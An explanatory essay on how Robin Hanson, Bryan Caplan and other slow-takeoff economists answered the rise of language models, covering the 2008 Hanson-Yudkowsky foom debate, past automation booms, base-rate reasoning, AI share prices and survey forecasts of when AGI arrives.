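# How slow-takeoff economists answered language models after ChatGPT

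## The slow-takeoff economists before ChatGPT

Slow takeoff is the view that the change to an economy dominated by artificial intelligence (AI) will spread over years and over many firms, whenever it begins. The rival view, foom, is that a single AI project could grow suddenly from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world. The economist most closely tied to slow takeoff is Robin Hanson of George Mason University in Virginia, who also holds the separate opinion that human-level AI is probably a century or more away. Many people came to the opposite conclusion about timing after the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, deciding that AI was close.

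Hanson came to economics from AI. His George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. The magazine Reason dates his AI research to 1984–1993. He went into the field because news articles in the early 1980s had persuaded him that AI was about to take over everything. He later told the political writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that the articles had duped him. After his AI research, he helped pioneer prediction markets, where people bet on a question and the price serves as the forecast.

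Like Hanson, Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, starts from base rates (how often something has happened in similar past cases) and likes to bet money on forecasts. The two hardly form a school of thought, though, and they disagree about whether a superintelligence is even plausible.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson argued about foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with whom he shared the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

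Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to professionals in 1968. Engelbart was right about the tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and Hanson saw no sign that its inventions had made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. His explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community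 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison. Natural selection produces better animals, but the process of selection hardly changes, and scientists produce better theories with much the same brains that the first farmers had. He argued that an AI that understood its own source code could improve its own ability to make improvements. It would be too weak to do this below some threshold, but past that point each gain would make the next one easier. He also pointed out that human brains differ little in design from chimpanzee brains yet achieve vastly more, which suggested to him that returns to better mind design do not diminish below the human level.

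Hanson was not persuaded by the mathematics. He argued that economies are full of loops in which growth in one thing speeds growth in another, and that together they nearly always produce steady exponential growth. A foom would need one loop far stronger than everything that dampens it. He also distinguished a system's architecture, its few most basic design choices, from its content, the many small parts and pieces of knowledge inside it. If a system's power comes mostly from content, which AI developers can copy, buy and share, the whole industry may grow quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. Hanson reckoned that going from unimportant to world-conquering took something like twenty orders of magnitude. Twenty brilliant architectural insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it by about a million, which is only six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky disputed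 this estimate. He pictured some years of ordinary work to reach the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build with molecular machinery and grow from there.

Hanson put the chance of such a sudden, unannounced rise by one hand-coded AI at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. In Hanson's summary, they disagreed about locality, or whether the growth would happen inside one project or across an economy. The evidence could not settle this, because Hanson's historical record contained no machine that rewrites itself, and Yudkowsky could not test his threshold without building one.

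Caplan did not take part in this exchange, but he commented at Econlib when the book appeared in 2013. He agreed with Hanson that if a superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson took the prospect seriously. He observed that clever adults, even those who study intelligence for a living, do not grow steadily cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off. His fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it." Readers replied in the comments that people cannot edit their brains as programmers edit software, and that a process can level off far above the human range. Both replies seem right, and the first is the more important because one of Yudkowsky's own premises was that humans cannot redesign themselves.

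### Speed and date are different questions

People who fear a sudden takeover often expect it soon, so it is easy to confuse how fast the change will go with when it will start. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was almost entirely about speed, and Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. They were not far apart on the date. Hanson, the leading critic of foom, listed among their points of agreement that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. He thought the first success would probably be a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. He estimated from trends in the necessary technology that this would take two to six decades, which puts it between 2028 and 2068.

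Others combined slow takeoff with a short timeline, meaning they expected very powerful AI to arrive early. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that AI would accelerate world growth over years, and he saw a substantial chance of this happening within about two decades. His reasoning also implies that slow takeoff brings earlier economic effects, because if very powerful AI follows a series of slightly weaker systems, those systems will already be changing the economy before it arrives.

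So an argument against foom, however good, is no argument for a late date. Hanson needed further premises for that.

### A growth model with sudden jumps

The word "slow" can also mislead about the size of the change Hanson expects. In June 2008, a few months before the debate, he published *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum. The article treats human history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth with abrupt transitions between them.

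| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson used population as the measure for the first era. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, and each switch took much less time than the previous era had needed to double once. If another transition followed the pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a slower range, about three months down to three weeks.) If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double yearly within three years of the first visible departure from trend. It might then grow a million-fold in the next two years, which is twenty doublings, or roughly one every five weeks. This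 scenario counts as slow because it takes years and the whole economy grows.

Most inventions cannot greatly speed up economic growth, because each improves only a small sector. Hanson noted that even perfect nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which was under a tenth of American output. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so he looked for something that could replace human labor. He pictured the tasks of an economy as a landscape, with the most human tasks on high ground and a sea of machine tasks around it. As machines improve, the water rises. Machines take over some jobs, but the remaining human jobs become more valuable, since doing one task better usually makes neighboring tasks worth more. Up to 2008, this gain in value had mostly outweighed the loss of jobs. But if many human jobs lie at about the same height, a small further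 rise would flood them all at once, and machines that think much like people would cause such a flood.

Growth then accelerates for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and now the workforce is made of computers. And a faster-growing economy uses more computers, which speeds up their improvement. The machines don't have to be cleverer than people, as long as they can do most important mental tasks as well as people do, at a falling price. Most income would then go to the owners of land, machines and firms. In the worst case for labor, machines take over every task and most people could not live on what they earn by working.

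The historical half of the model is the weaker half. It rests on two well-attested transitions and on older ones that Hanson himself called speculative. Yudkowsky objected that the method predicts the same doubling time whether the next big invention is a self-improving AI or a set of drugs worth five IQ points each, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Hanson answered that he meant an average over whatever might come next. That is a fair defence, but it means that a forecast for human-level AI in particular has to rest on the three economic reasons. Some of his fellow economic bloggers also doubted that brain emulation would work. A writer at Econlib (2008) thought it impossible because a brain depends on the experiences of its body. An emulator that had never learned to catch a baseball in that body, the writer argued, could not direct it to catch one. The writer had failed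 to convince Hanson of this in person.

The model does not date the next transition precisely. If the eras all contain a similar number of doublings, the transition was already overdue in 2008; a comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains suggested about 2075. Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had estimated "roughly another century and a half" using a different argument, based on the supply of investment capital. That estimate is close to the 2150 date he defended after ChatGPT. He was also less sure than the magazine made him sound. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the article's opening was too bold, and that his last draft had said the economy "may" go through such a break, while the printed version said he expected it to.

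### A century or more

By 2019 Hanson was saying, without much qualification, that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He gave this estimate in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when AI might arrive. His 2008 projection of "two to six decades" was for emulations, which he described in the interview as a different scenario, so the two estimates don't flatly contradict each other.

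Hanson's argument depended on what he called lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big pieces. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If everything depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year, and he granted that this would be reason enough to start preparing. If progress instead accumulates through many small steps, as he assumed, the arrival date will probably be close to the average, and the chance of an early arrival is well below half a percent a year. That chance also depends on how far the field has already come, and a field that has taken seventy years to get halfway is unlikely to finish in the next five.

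The small-steps premise therefore makes an early surprise unlikely only if AI is still far from the goal. To show that it was, Hanson relied on researchers with long and broad experience, who by his account almost all said they were not close. Many AI researchers gave forty or fifty years when asked for a date, but he discounted those answers because he thought people are overconfident about distant abstractions. The same researchers gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to extrapolate from how far researchers had come on their own problems in twenty years. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on expert opinion and a steady pace of research, either of which could change. Hanson conceded that the pace could change, saying that past experience would stop being relevant if the regime changed.

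Asya Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, thought that much of Hanson's disagreement with people who work on AI risk came from this long timeline. Hanson told her that the problem was still too distant to justify building a research field around it, but that a few people should always be checking whether it was time to build one.

### What arrived in November 2022

Hanson's interviewers were asking about what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Some writers look to test scores for evidence that AGI exists, and others wait for machines to take over jobs.

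A language model is a program that predicts text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the total of −log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it). To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers turn the model into an assistant with a second round of training. People write example answers and rank the model's attempts, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer.

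OpenAI had already described GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which made such a model available on a free chat page. Anyone could ask the same program in ordinary language for an essay, a translation or computer code and get a usable reply. Six days before the release, the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) included a segment on whether the current AI boom differed from past ones.

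Language models did not fit the 2008 debate very well. Hanson had named two feasible routes to machine intelligence, programming it by hand and copying a brain. Language models follow neither, since their developers write a learning procedure and the models learn most of the rest from text. That fits his old complaint that AI researchers focused too much on architecture and gave their systems too little content. It fits less well with the view he gave AI Impacts, that intelligence is a large collection of specialised tools, because one training objective had produced passable work on a very wide range of tasks. Hanson did not think language models changed when human-level AI would arrive. He told Hanania that such systems were getting closer, but that the question was whether they could do nearly everything a human mind can do, and that ChatGPT was "just not close to that".

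## Language models as another automation boom

Hanson discounted ChatGPT partly because he thought he had seen it all before. An automation boom is a burst of investment in machines that replace human work, with excitement and alarm about them. In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, he wrote on Overcoming Bias, in a post called *AI Risk, Again*, that such bursts had come "roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s". The passage is one paragraph in a post mainly about foom and regulation, but he had been making the same point for years. Put together from his posts and interviews, the argument goes like this:

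1. Bursts of excitement and worry about automation have recurred about every thirty years.
2. In each of them, people had just seen impressive demonstrations of machines doing new things.
3. In each of them, many people forecast that machines would soon do all human work.
4. Those forecasts were all wrong.
5. Today's burst is not clearly different from the earlier ones.
6. So today's forecasts are probably wrong too.

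The conclusion concerns only the imminent automation of all work, so someone could accept it and still think language models very useful. In the same post, Hanson also expected the world economy to enter an AI-dominated era at some point in the next few centuries.

### Hanson's own boom

As a graduate student at the University of Chicago in 1982 or 1983, Hanson came across journal articles by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat about Eurisko, a program that improved on his earlier one for mathematics. The articles and excited press coverage drew Hanson to Silicon Valley in 1984. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was young, naive and impressionable at the time.

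By about 1986 he had become disillusioned with academic AI research and wrote a parable about it, which Hanson reprinted around 2014 in *This Time Isn't Different*. A prospector brings a large gold nugget to the capital of a kingdom short of gold. The king pays for a gold center, staffed by academics whose papers on gold look much like their earlier papers on silver. They drive bulldozers around a field near the freeway, find nothing, and decide to work on better tools instead. They also build sand hills within sight of the castle and fill them with polished gold bars. After many years the king loses patience and stops the funding. A postscript adds that the hills did contain gold, and still do.

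Hanson's parable of the sand hills fairly illustrates a possible flaw in demonstrations: the people giving them choose the task. Hanson saw what was wrong with the boom while he was part of it, but he admitted that he was still too optimistic about near-term AI when he wrote the parable.

In the 2014 post he also offered a reason why the forecasts keep failing. If jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over, and are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude, then even steady exponential improvement in machines displaces workers slowly. If the jobs covered twenty orders of magnitude, a tenfold improvement would let machines take over only one more job in twenty. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of a book by the software engineer Martin Ford, Hanson (2015) supported this by noting that computer prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years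 while machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate.

Without this, the argument is only a list of past disappointments. But in 2008 Hanson had described the opposite case, in which many jobs require about the same level of machine ability, so a small improvement automates them all together. He wrote in the review that there was no particular reason to expect such a clump of jobs just ahead. Steady displacement in the past is good evidence about the jobs machines can already do, but much weaker evidence about the jobs they can't do yet, and Hanson thought most jobs were still in that second group.

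### The bust he forecast in 2016

Hanson applied the argument to deep learning, the method behind today's language models, in the Overcoming Bias post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016). He compared two imaginary inventions in plumbing. One makes every kind of pipe cheaper, and its total benefit might be comparable to everything the world spends on pipes. The other improves only the very largest pipes, which allows spectacular demonstrations and attracts press coverage, but the economy gains much less because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones.

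Hanson thought deep learning was suited to large prediction problems, since it did best with huge quantities of data and scarce, expensive specialists, but most firms had only small ones. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that wanted advanced machine learning needed to clean up their data and run linear regression, a simple and very old statistical method. Hanson had also heard that in the areas where prediction was worth most, most attempts to use the new methods produced less net value than the old ones would have.

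He contrasted this with a well-known 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. If that were right, he argued, the prediction industry would soon have to earn a substantial fraction of world income, and investors who foresaw this would have pushed up share prices far more than they had. Self-driving cars might displace most drivers within a few decades, but that would be within the historical range. Job losses would clearly exceed that range only if ten more occupations of that size disappeared in the same period. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on grander hopes.

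The Economist noted in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that research interest in AI was still declining as late as 2020, until programs that generate text and images revived it. But AI had not had a bust close to the scale of the railway or dot-com busts.

The pipe analogy also fits language models badly. Training one is extremely expensive, but the developer pays that cost only once. A small firm with no data and no specialists can then use the model to draft a letter for very little money, which is much closer to an improvement in all pipes. Hanson's test applies to language models better than his analogy does, because a technology about to replace half of all workers would still have to earn an enormous income first.

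### "Toward the tail end"

The Future of Life Institute published its interview with Hanson on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most recent AI products he mentioned were GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E.

Hanson told the host, Gus Docker, that the world was "more toward the tail end" of the 2010s boom, or at least past its peak. Docker took this to mean that a slump might be coming, with less funding and fewer papers. Hanson more or less agreed, but noted that plenty of work had been done during earlier slumps.

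Hanson had looked for signs that this boom was different. If investors expected a new computing technology to transform the economy, they would bid up the price of suitable computers and of the firms likely to own the software. They had done something similar in the late 1990s, when AI was part of the excitement (IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997). Hanson judged that technology shares had moved less dramatically in the ten years to 2022. He had also studied about 900 kinds of American job from 1999 to 2019. The rate of automation had not risen, and the features that predicted which jobs were automated had not changed. Jobs that became more automated showed no matching change in wages or in the number of workers. He also wanted to know whether customers were paying for products like GPT-3, and had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that revenue from such products would stay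 small.

These were sensible things to check, and the answers seem fair for 2022. But the largest burst of interest in AI so far came afterward. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes people and firms adopting chatbots much faster than they adopted earlier computing inventions, and a construction boom in data centers and chip factories that accounted for a significant share of recent American growth.

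So the remark about the tail end was wrong. Either the boom of the 2010s had not peaked, or a bigger one began about a decade later, though a thirty-year rhythm would have put the next one in the 2040s. Hanson did not claim he could date booms to the year, and this boom may also disappoint even if he got the timing wrong. But the thirty-year spacing failed its first test after he described it to Docker, and he repeated it in March 2023 without commenting on the failure.

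### What five failures are worth

Hanson told Docker that outsiders have trouble judging a small group of passionate advocates, who know all the details, against a large number of sceptics who have other things to do. They can learn something, though, if similar advocates have made similar forecasts before. If five such forecasts have come to nothing, he said, the chance this time is "maybe no more than one in five". He added that a one-in-five chance could still deserve attention.

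A standard way to put a number on such a record is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Before looking at the record, treat every possible success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure shifts weight towards low values of *p*. Averaging *p* over what remains gives

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

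Five failures and no successes give 1/7, or about 14%. Neither this nor Hanson's one in five is negligible for an event as large as the end of most human work. If the present boom lasts thirty years, a one in seven chance spread over that period is about half a percent a year. Hanson had told AI Impacts that a yearly risk of that size would justify preparing.

His own probability was apparently lower. He told Docker that he thought fast AI progress was more likely than UFOs being aliens, which he put at one in a thousand, but he was not sure how much more likely. Five failed booms are not enough to justify lowering the estimate from one in seven to near one in a thousand. That requires other premises, chiefly that AI still has very far to go and advances in small steps.

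Caplan used a much harsher base rate in *AI Bet!* (January 2023), where he announced a wager on whether an AI could pass his exams. He put the rate at which new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at "at least 95%", which leaves AI at most one chance in twenty. To reach one in twenty by Laplace's rule, a forecaster would need eighteen failures and no successes. Caplan did not list the technologies or explain how he counted them, so the figure is best read as an expression of his scepticism.

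The two economists were also estimating the chances of different events. Hanson gave a one in five chance that machines would soon take over all work, while Caplan gave a one in twenty chance that a new technology would live up to its promises. A technology could fall well short of its promises and still change many jobs. A reader replied under Caplan's post that someone who always predicts failure will be right more than 95% of the time and will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious. That is a good objection to using the base rate alone, but the base rate works as a starting point if the forecaster then adjusts it for evidence about the particular technology.

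### Counting the booms

Hanson listed different earlier booms in two interviews, and the pattern is loose enough to fit almost any date. He told AI Impacts about booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s. He told Docker about booms in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s, as well as a scare in the 1820s, when people feared that the machines of the Industrial Revolution would take all the jobs. On the second list, the gaps from the 1910s to the 2010s are twenty, thirty, twenty and thirty years, an average of twenty-five.

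It is also doubtful that each boom brought forecasts of imminent full automation. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation". Hanson had this kind of failed forecast in mind.

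Even in that period, some of the most famous examples are weaker than they look. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many kinds of job. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) pointed out that almost three-quarters of those predictions had not yet proved wrong.

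The boom of the early 1980s, which drew Hanson in, is the most awkward case. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Some of them worked, including one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The forecast collection Muehlhauser used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling. Hanson remembers gushing news articles, and no doubt there were some, but most experts had not made the same forecasts as the press. Since ChatGPT, many of the people who build the systems have made such forecasts themselves, which makes the present boom look more like that of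 the 1960s.

How much the count matters is easy to see from Laplace's rule:

| Earlier booms counted as failures | Number | Chance this time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wave of 1956–1973 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 1930s, 1960s, 1980s or 1990s | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| 1820s, 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s | 5 | 1 in 7 |
| The number needed to match Caplan's rate | 18 | 1 in 20 |

The strict count probably excludes too much, since the fears of the 1930s were about machines and jobs, though nobody had a computer yet. Still, a careful historian could defend any figure from one in three to one in seven.

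Every past forecast that machines were about to take over all human work has been wrong, but that record is less informative than it sounds. Full automation can happen for the first time only once, and every earlier forecast that it was imminent will have been wrong. Someone could therefore cite the same perfect record of failure the year before it happens. The strength of the evidence depends on how many forecasts have failed, and nobody agrees on that number.

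### Which past cases are the right ones

Laplace's rule also assumes that every boom has the same underlying chance of reaching the goal. This is not quite true, because each boom began with better machines than the one before. If ability accumulates towards a fixed goal, later booms are more likely to reach it. Hanson would answer that the goal is so many orders of magnitude away that this hardly matters yet, but that is again a claim about distance and has to be defended separately.

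A reader of *AI Risk, Again*, commenting on Overcoming Bias, called part of the dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Hanson compares language models to past bursts of worry about automation, none of which came true. Caplan compares them to other new technologies. Someone more hopeful might choose general purpose technologies such as steam or electricity, which are used across most industries and all changed the economy a great deal. But people put an invention in that class only after it has succeeded, so the class overstates how often inventions transform the economy. Hanson's class understates it, because a machine that had replaced most workers would not appear in a list of scares.

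The same reader thought that Yudkowsky had a concrete "inside view" of the danger, while Hanson relied on broad historical trends. Hanson replied that nobody could have a concrete view of systems that nobody had yet seen, so Yudkowsky's reasoning was abstract too. This was a reasonable answer about foom in 2023, and in the post he had described chatbots as especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared. The answer is weaker now because many of the systems of late 2026 do work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and forecasters can study them as well as history.

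Whether the present boom is different depends partly on its demonstrations. Hanson told AI Impacts that in every boom people's main evidence was how cool the demos were. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a bigger jump than smooth progress would produce, but thought it was within the range seen over the previous seventy years. Unlike AlphaGo, ChatGPT let its users choose the tasks, so its weaknesses were as public as its strengths, and nobody had to take the developer's word for its value. The range of tasks, rather than commercial use alone, sets language models apart from the expert systems of the 1980s. Those systems also had paying customers, but each covered one narrow field.

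### Hype cycles are not very regular

In the research firm Gartner's popular "hype cycle" model, excitement about a technology builds to a peak and collapses into a "trough of disillusionment" before the technology is slowly and widely adopted. Technologists often cite the model to reassure investors that a slump is temporary. Hanson's argument depends on a different pattern, in which booms collapse and the promised change doesn't come.

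The Economist tested the model with several decades of Gartner's own data, extending work that the investor Michael Mullany had done in 2016. Only perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not recover. Many others, including cloud computing, solar power and social media, reached wide use without a crash. Gartner places technologies on its curve by judgment, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the magazine that one could conclude little from such "vibe-based data".

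The figures are limited evidence, but they suggest that a boom in AI need not lead to a slump, nor a slump to a recovery. They also count against Caplan's 95%, since well over 5% of Gartner's technologies ended up in wide use. He could reply that a technology may spread widely and still disappoint its promoters. The Economist itself noted that earlier versions of AI had gone through decades of excitement and despair without reaching the final stage, which is Hanson's point.

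Language models have not followed the curve neatly. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner had put generative AI in the trough that year, as companies found they lacked the skills and rules to manage it. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) still described AI investment as strong, which would be unusual in a trough, though companies were getting uneven value from it.

### Whether a crash would prove the point

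Judging by earlier crashes, a collapse in AI shares would be weak evidence that the technology had failed, though many people would draw that conclusion. According to EconoFact, American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build new lines in the 19th century. When investors would no longer buy all their bonds, many of the companies went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed. The railroads later brought large returns to the economy. Similarly, according to The Economist, 135 big internet companies failed after the dot-com crash of 2000, but the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had laid became the infrastructure of today's internet.

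A crash can happen because the technology does less than people hoped. It can also happen because competition passes the gains to customers and leaves little profit for the firms that funded the boom, even if the technology works very well. A third cause is the arrival of a better technology. Canals were useful until railroads made them redundant, and EconoFact suggests that a better kind of AI could do the same to language models. Only the first cause would support Hanson's argument, and a fall in share prices doesn't show which cause is responsible.

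High share prices are slightly more informative, because Hanson had named them in advance as a sign to look for. He did not find them in 2022, but by December 2025 the Shiller ratio was close to its dot-com peak, largely because of seven technology firms, according to EconoFact. The ratio compares American share prices with ten years of average earnings. Its rise means that investors now expect about as much as they did in the late 1990s, when their expectations turned out to be too high, at least for the following few years.

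EconoFact reported that Nvidia and other makers of advanced chips were earning enormous sums, while income from the use of AI software was still quite limited. Investors could therefore lose money in a crash while the firms that use AI continued to benefit.

Investors were nervous by the autumn of 2026. Some Wall Street analysts said in September that the long rise in AI shares was ending (CBS News, *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*). On 23 November, Krugman (2026) argued in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that a bubble in these shares was bursting, and that investors had begun to take the old warnings about it much more seriously over the past few weeks. He said he was less sure than when he had diagnosed the American housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is radically new and historical patterns might not apply, but he thought they probably would.

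In the busts that EconoFact describes, investment collapses, share prices fall sharply and financial distress is widespread among the firms that overinvested. By early December 2026 many AI shares had fallen, but investment had not collapsed and distress was not widespread. Gartner had still called investment strong in October. The bust that Hanson forecast in 2016, and thought was perhaps beginning in 2022, had not happened.

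## Dating AGI by the automation of most jobs

Two people can agree about what today's models do and still date AGI more than a century apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means much better at some tasks than at others that look no harder. Hanson dates AGI to about 2150. They disagree partly about the pace of progress, but much of the gap comes from different views of what would count as AGI.

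### Scores, ability and replacement

Forecasters use at least three tests for AGI, and often do not say which:

- Benchmark test: AGI has arrived when a model matches skilled people on a wide range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI models.
- Ability test: AGI has arrived when machines could do each job as well as people do, if someone tried to use them for it.
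- Replacement test: AGI has arrived when machines actually do most of the work that people now do for pay, at a cost that competes with wages. Another name for this event is broad labor automation.

Machines would normally pass the tests in that order, because few firms would replace staff with a machine that could not do the job.

The ability test should also include cost, because a machine that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would replace very few accountants. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, wrote that the price of Fable 5.2 is not justified for many tasks. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure models where the best ones are worth the most. That is a sensible choice for comparing models, but a high score on such a benchmark is little evidence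 about the average job.

### Why Hanson watches jobs

Hanson uses the replacement test. He told AI Impacts that the automation of American jobs over time could serve as a proxy for AI progress, and he told the Future of Life Institute that an important milestone would come when computers and software earned as much as human workers. In February 2024, on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "Is AGI Far?", he argued that chess and routine benchmarks are not good predictors of how AI will perform in the economy.

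One reason, from the same conversation, is that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. If a score depends mostly on computing power, it can rise quickly while automation continues at its old rate. Hanson had given the Future of Life Institute another reason. Over seventy years of computing, he said, most improvements had helped only particular applications, and very few had helped every industry. A program's skill at chess is therefore weak evidence about its skill at anything else. Hanson's job data showed no speed-up in automation after IBM's chess victory.

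The argument is strong for chess but weaker for language models, since a chess program can only play chess, while one language model can write code, translate and answer exam questions. But Hanson's conclusion has better evidence than chess. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from realistic job tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 matched the industry experts soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

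Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, rather than models from people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test.

A forecaster can therefore expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have a long timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil argued that it was several decades away. A crucial difference between them was how far they trusted benchmarks as a measure of progress. Forecasters with short and longer timelines predicted AI progress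 in 2025 about equally well, so a good record at predicting scores does not show who is right about when AI will automate most jobs.

### Two dates from one survey

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked the researchers about human-level machines in two ways.

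A group of 1,714 researchers gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, with 774 respondents, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives once it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation better than people and at a lower cost. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

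The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds of full automation of labor until 2116. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two earlier rounds of the survey had shown a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round.

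| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both 2047 and 2116 are estimates of when machines will be able to do everything, not of when they will actually be doing it. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the later date as requiring economic deployment, but the survey question asked about feasibility. Grace and colleagues thought some respondents might have made the same mistake. They also suggested that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations, or may become more cautious after considering truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which the survey asked about first. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue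 without major disruption. Grace and colleagues did not know which explanation for the gap between the two dates was right.

The 2116 date gives Hanson little support, although it is fairly close to his own. Nobody in the survey was asked when machines would replace most workers, and other researchers who answered a nearly identical question gave a date 69 years earlier.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers. Half of the respondents named the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For machines outperforming people at every task, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34 years. When asked about the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large group of researchers gave probabilities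 near zero and another gave probabilities near one, so a date in the middle describes few of them. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that other writers had reported the 2047 figure far more widely than the 2116 one.

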